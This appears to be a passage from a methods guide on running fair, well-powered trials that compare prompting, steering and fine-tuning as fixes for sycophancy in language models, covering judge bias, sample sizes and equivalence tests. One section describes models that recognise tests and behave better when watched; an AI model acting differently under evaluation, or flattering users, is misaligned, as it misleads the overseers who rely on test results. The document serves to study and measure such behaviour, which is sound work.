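Researchers tend to find that their own method wins, so each method should be tuned by a separate team that believes in it. All the teams should get the same practice questions, staff time and computing budget. This can't be perfectly fair, because prompting mainly takes staff time and fine-tuning mainly takes computing. It helps if each team records its best score so far on the practice questions after every attempt, because a method that was still improving when the budget ran out may have lost only because it needed more tuning.

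Another team builds the neutral arms, and it must search as hard as the others. If the prompting team tries 20 wordings and keeps the best, the neutral prompt should also be the best of 20. Otherwise the difference between their results will include the benefit of searching as well as that of the warning against sycophancy.

Someone outside the teams should also check that each intervention is a serious version of its method. Schünemann and colleagues accepted that therapists had followed a treatment only if the study described the treatment in detail and external raters confirmed that the therapists had followed it. For an intervention on a model, an outsider can read the prompt and the training data and rerun the code.

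When tuning ends, the teams hand over their prompts, vectors and training recipes, which can't be changed afterwards. A separate group then runs the trial, using test questions it wrote and kept secret. It has already published the comparisons it plans to make, the sample sizes and the differences it would consider important.

The testing group should run all arms side by side on the same computers, because Kaplan found that scores for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as many effects worth detecting. The group also needs a rule for unfinished replies. Kaplan's original Qwen model almost always finished, but the version trained on correct advice ran out of space at least once on 30% of questions, and the version trained on harmful advice did so on 40%. Dropping those replies would remove different questions from different arms. Raj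 instead removed a question from every steering condition if any one of them failed to finish, so all conditions were compared on the same questions. The failures should still count against the intervention.

### Checking the test and the judge

A benchmark can be unreliable even if researchers use it carefully. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a standard set of measures for comparing sparse autoencoders. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on two of the measures the longer they trained. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each. On several measures, each round of training produced a different winner, so a clear winner from a single round would have been mostly luck.

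Researchers can check a sycophancy test by using it on models whose differences they already know. First they test the unmodified model twice, which should show no difference. Kaplan did this with 40 versions of the models and found a significant difference between the two self-interest scores in only two versions, as expected by chance at the 5% level. Then they train copies of the model on data with different shares of sycophantic replies. Copies trained on a larger share should score higher for sycophancy. The questions should also leave room for change. If the model already gives a good answer 97% of the time, an intervention can add at most 3 percentage points.

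An LLM judge will have to grade most of the replies. It should receive them in random order, without the system prompt or the name of the arm. A cold tone may still reveal which replies came from the accuracy prompt.

Studies seem to disagree about how much the judge matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark with three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise.

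The two results are compatible because Messing studied the scores themselves and Kaplan studied differences between arms. A strict judge lowers every arm's score, but most of that effect cancels when one arm's score is subtracted from another's. Kaplan also measured the judge's noise by having the same judge grade the same replies twice, which can't reveal a bias that affects both gradings.

A judge's bias distorts the comparison between arms if they differ in a trait that the judge scores too high or too low. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows this with invented data. A developer adds instructions for plain writing to a system prompt, which really improves the replies by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens them. The judge gives long replies higher scores, so it finds no improvement (−0.08 points). A person then grades 15 randomly chosen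 replies from each condition, and the judge's scores agree closely with those grades (0.83 out of 1) despite the bias. Using the same grades to correct the judge's scores gives an improvement of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). In a sycophancy trial, a judge that gives confident replies higher scores could favour whichever arm makes the model sound most confident.

The correction, called prediction-powered inference, is simple in its basic form:

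corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge finds sycophancy in 7% of an arm's replies. People also grade a random sample of those replies and find sycophancy in 9% of the sample, while the judge finds it in 6%. The corrected rate for the arm is 7 + (9 − 6) = 10%. Each arm needs its own human-graded sample, because the judge may make different mistakes in different arms.

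The correction is needed even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, uncorrected scores from biased judges gave the most false positives when agreement was about 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually consider excellent. This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error to obscure its bias, so the bias shows up as a significant difference. Arawjo recommends always correcting, using at least 30 human labels per condition that were not used to develop the judge.

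Sometimes the judge is too inaccurate to use. Luo and colleagues required their judge to score at least 0.80 on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. It scored 0.562, so they based their main conclusions about free replies on ratings from three people.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, this will often have little effect on the comparison as long as the model recognises the test equally often in every arm. But an intervention may change how often that happens.

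Suppose a model gives sycophantic replies 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 25% of the time otherwise, and that neither of two interventions changes those rates. The first leaves the model recognising the test in 15% of conversations, and the second raises this to 75%:

first: 0.15 × 5 + 0.85 × 25 = 22%

second: 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 25 = 10%

The second intervention seems to cut sycophancy by more than half, yet users would notice no difference.

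How often a model recognizes that it is being tested can vary widely with how it was trained or prompted. Kaplan counted how often Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning. The unmodified model and all the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11% to 15% of questions. The rate was 34% after training on risky financial advice, and 75% when the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful medical advice. Kaplan chose the list of words to count after seeing the data, so the exact figures are uncertain. There was no sign that recognition affected the results, because the questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less change than the others.

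In the sycophancy trial, an instruction to put accuracy first might make a conversation look more like a test, and fine-tuning might make the question format familiar. Researchers should therefore count mentions of testing in each arm and include conversations that closely resemble real use. Comparing only the replies that never mention a test can bias the comparison, because the interventions affect which replies those are. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

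### How many answers the trial needs

For a graded score, such as warmth from 1 to 7, the arithmetic is the same as in a therapy trial. The rule of roughly 16/d² cases per group comes from

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.2, each arm needs about 392 independent cases.

For a rate, the variance depends on the rate itself. If neutral fine-tuning leaves 10% of replies sycophantic and targeted fine-tuning leaves 7%, detecting the difference takes

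n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03²

which is about 1,350 independent answers in each arm.

Several answers to the same question are not independent, because some questions are more likely than others to elicit misaligned behavior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so each arm needs about 5,000 answers across 500 questions.

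Treating related answers as independent can make a small study look large. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions, and scores on questions from the same rule correlated at about 0.9. The benchmark had the precision of only about 130 independent questions, a fortieth of its apparent size, and could not distinguish between its top three models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging all the answers to a prompt and its paraphrases before comparing prompts. In one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

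Putting the same questions to every arm saves a great deal. A hard question is usually hard in both arms, and subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the arms varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure the randomness of each arm's answers to a single question, and K is the number of answers per question. Repeating questions reduces the effect of the σ² terms but not of ω².

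The table applies this to the fall from 10% to 7%, again with a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question. The last three rows also assume that question difficulty is correlated between the two arms.

| Design | Questions | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Different questions, ten answers each | 500 | 5,000 |
| Same questions, one answer each, difficulty correlated at 0.8 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
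| Same questions, ten answers each, difficulty correlated at 0.5 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Same questions, ten answers each, difficulty correlated at 0.8 | 180 | 1,800 |

Comparing models on the same questions reduces noise most when researchers also average several answers to each question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same with a programming benchmark of 164 questions. Two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis used one answer per question and ignored the fact that both models answered the same questions. Pairing the questions or averaging the answers alone reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Miller warns against reducing randomness by making the model always choose its most likely words, since that changes the behaviour under study.

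A paired test can still need more questions when some of them are related. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on a benchmark with 14 subjects. Grouping questions by subject typically doubled the number needed, but for one pair of models it multiplied the number by more than 30, because the gap between them came mostly from a few subjects. An intervention that works only on medical questions would increase the number needed in the same way.

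Testing more contrasts also requires more answers. Eight arms make 28 pairs, but researchers can address all three senses of the question with only the six contrasts in the first table. With a standard correction, the strongest of the six results must reach a significance level of 0.05/6, which takes about 54% more answers than a single test at 0.05 for the same chance of detection. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two models, so researchers can also test all eight arms together.

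These numbers assume perfect grading, and an imperfect judge makes human labels the main limit. If people label L of an arm's N judged answers, and the judge's scores correlate with theirs at r, Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human-graded answers as

L / (1 − r² × (1 − L/N))

With 30 labels, 1,350 answers and a good judge (r² = 0.8), the effective sample size is about 138, a tenth of what the trial needs. If the judge graded 3,000 independent answers in each arm, people would have to label about 420 per arm to reach the required size. Thirty labels, the minimum for a valid correction, are far too few to detect a 3-point difference.

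### Why separate training runs matter

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data gives slightly different results when the order of the examples or the random starting values of the LoRA change. Five thousand answers from one fine-tuned model give precise information about that model, but they count as only one case for a claim about the training method, because they don't show how much results vary between runs.

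Suppose sycophancy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs of each method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 3 × √(2/3), or about 2.4 points, however many questions the researchers ask. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 16 runs of each. If the standard deviation were 1 point, by the same calculation two runs of each would be enough, though researchers would need a few more to estimate the variation.

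Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a new random seed, and the behaviour agreed within the margin of error. That is encouraging, but two runs are little evidence of how much a larger set would vary. Some variation also comes from the data, so a general claim about targeted training needs several sets of examples, preferably by different writers. The same applies to prompts and vectors. For example, a claim about prompting as a method needs good prompts from several people, because one prompt's success is evidence about that prompt. All of these runs use one model, so a claim about models in general needs tests on others.

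### Showing that two methods are equally good

If the steering vector and the tuned prompt do not differ significantly, researchers still need to run an equivalence test, with the margin fixed in advance. They check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

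With a margin of d = 0.2 and a true difference of exactly zero, an 80% chance of success takes

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.2²

or about 430 independent cases in each arm. If the true difference is 0.1, well inside the margin, the number rises to about 1,240, because the interval then has much less room on one side.

An equivalence margin of d = 0.2 may suit a graded score but is too wide for a rare failure. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, so the margin would be 6. Methods that left 10% and 5% of replies sycophantic could then count as equivalent, though one would produce twice as many bad replies. For failure rates, researchers should set the margin in percentage points, based on how much harm the extra failures would do.

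### Reading the results

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| A real intervention beats both no intervention and its neutral counterpart | It works, and at least part of the effect comes from its named ingredient |
| The real and neutral versions both beat no intervention, and are equivalent to each other | It works, but the named ingredient adds nothing important |
| The real version beats no intervention, but its comparison with the neutral version is inconclusive | It works, for unknown reasons |
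| Targeted training wins the near test and general training wins the far tests | The better choice depends on how often real use resembles the near test |
| A specialised method is equivalent to the tuned prompt on every outcome | The prompt is the better choice if it costs less |
| The model corrects mistaken users more but also contradicts correct ones | It has become more disagreeable, not more accurate |
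| A method wins in some training runs and loses in others | There is no reliable winner yet |

If two methods have equal total effects, researchers should also compare how far each beats its own neutral counterpart and check whether the two help on the same questions. Similar results would make a shared cause more plausible but would not prove it.

A surprising result may come from a flaw in the trial. If the neutral prompt reduces sycophancy as much as the tuned one, researchers should check that the neutral prompt doesn't hint at accuracy and didn't make the model suspect it was being tested.

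### Cheap and costly safeguards

Many of the safeguards require very few resources. They include writing a neutral prompt, freezing the settings, publishing the plan, hiding from the judge which arm produced each response, testing the unmodified model twice and asking every arm the same questions. Placebo vectors take only computing time. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates sample sizes, accounts for related questions and corrects for multiple comparisons. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides a checklist for reporting these choices.

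Extra judges can be worth the cost. Messing estimated that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error of the safety benchmark's score, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Human labels, repeated training and separate teams are expensive. Sixteen runs for each of three kinds of fine-tuning make 48 runs, and 420 labels in each of eight arms make 3,360 labels. Outside replication is also expensive, because another group has to tune the methods again on a different model with new questions, but it is the best protection against mistakes that all of the original teams shared.

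A small team can save money by answering only one of the three questions. To decide whether steering is worth using instead of a prompt, the team needs to compare only the tuned prompt, the steering vector and no intervention. It can leave out the placebos and all the fine-tuning, as long as it makes no claim about why the better method works.
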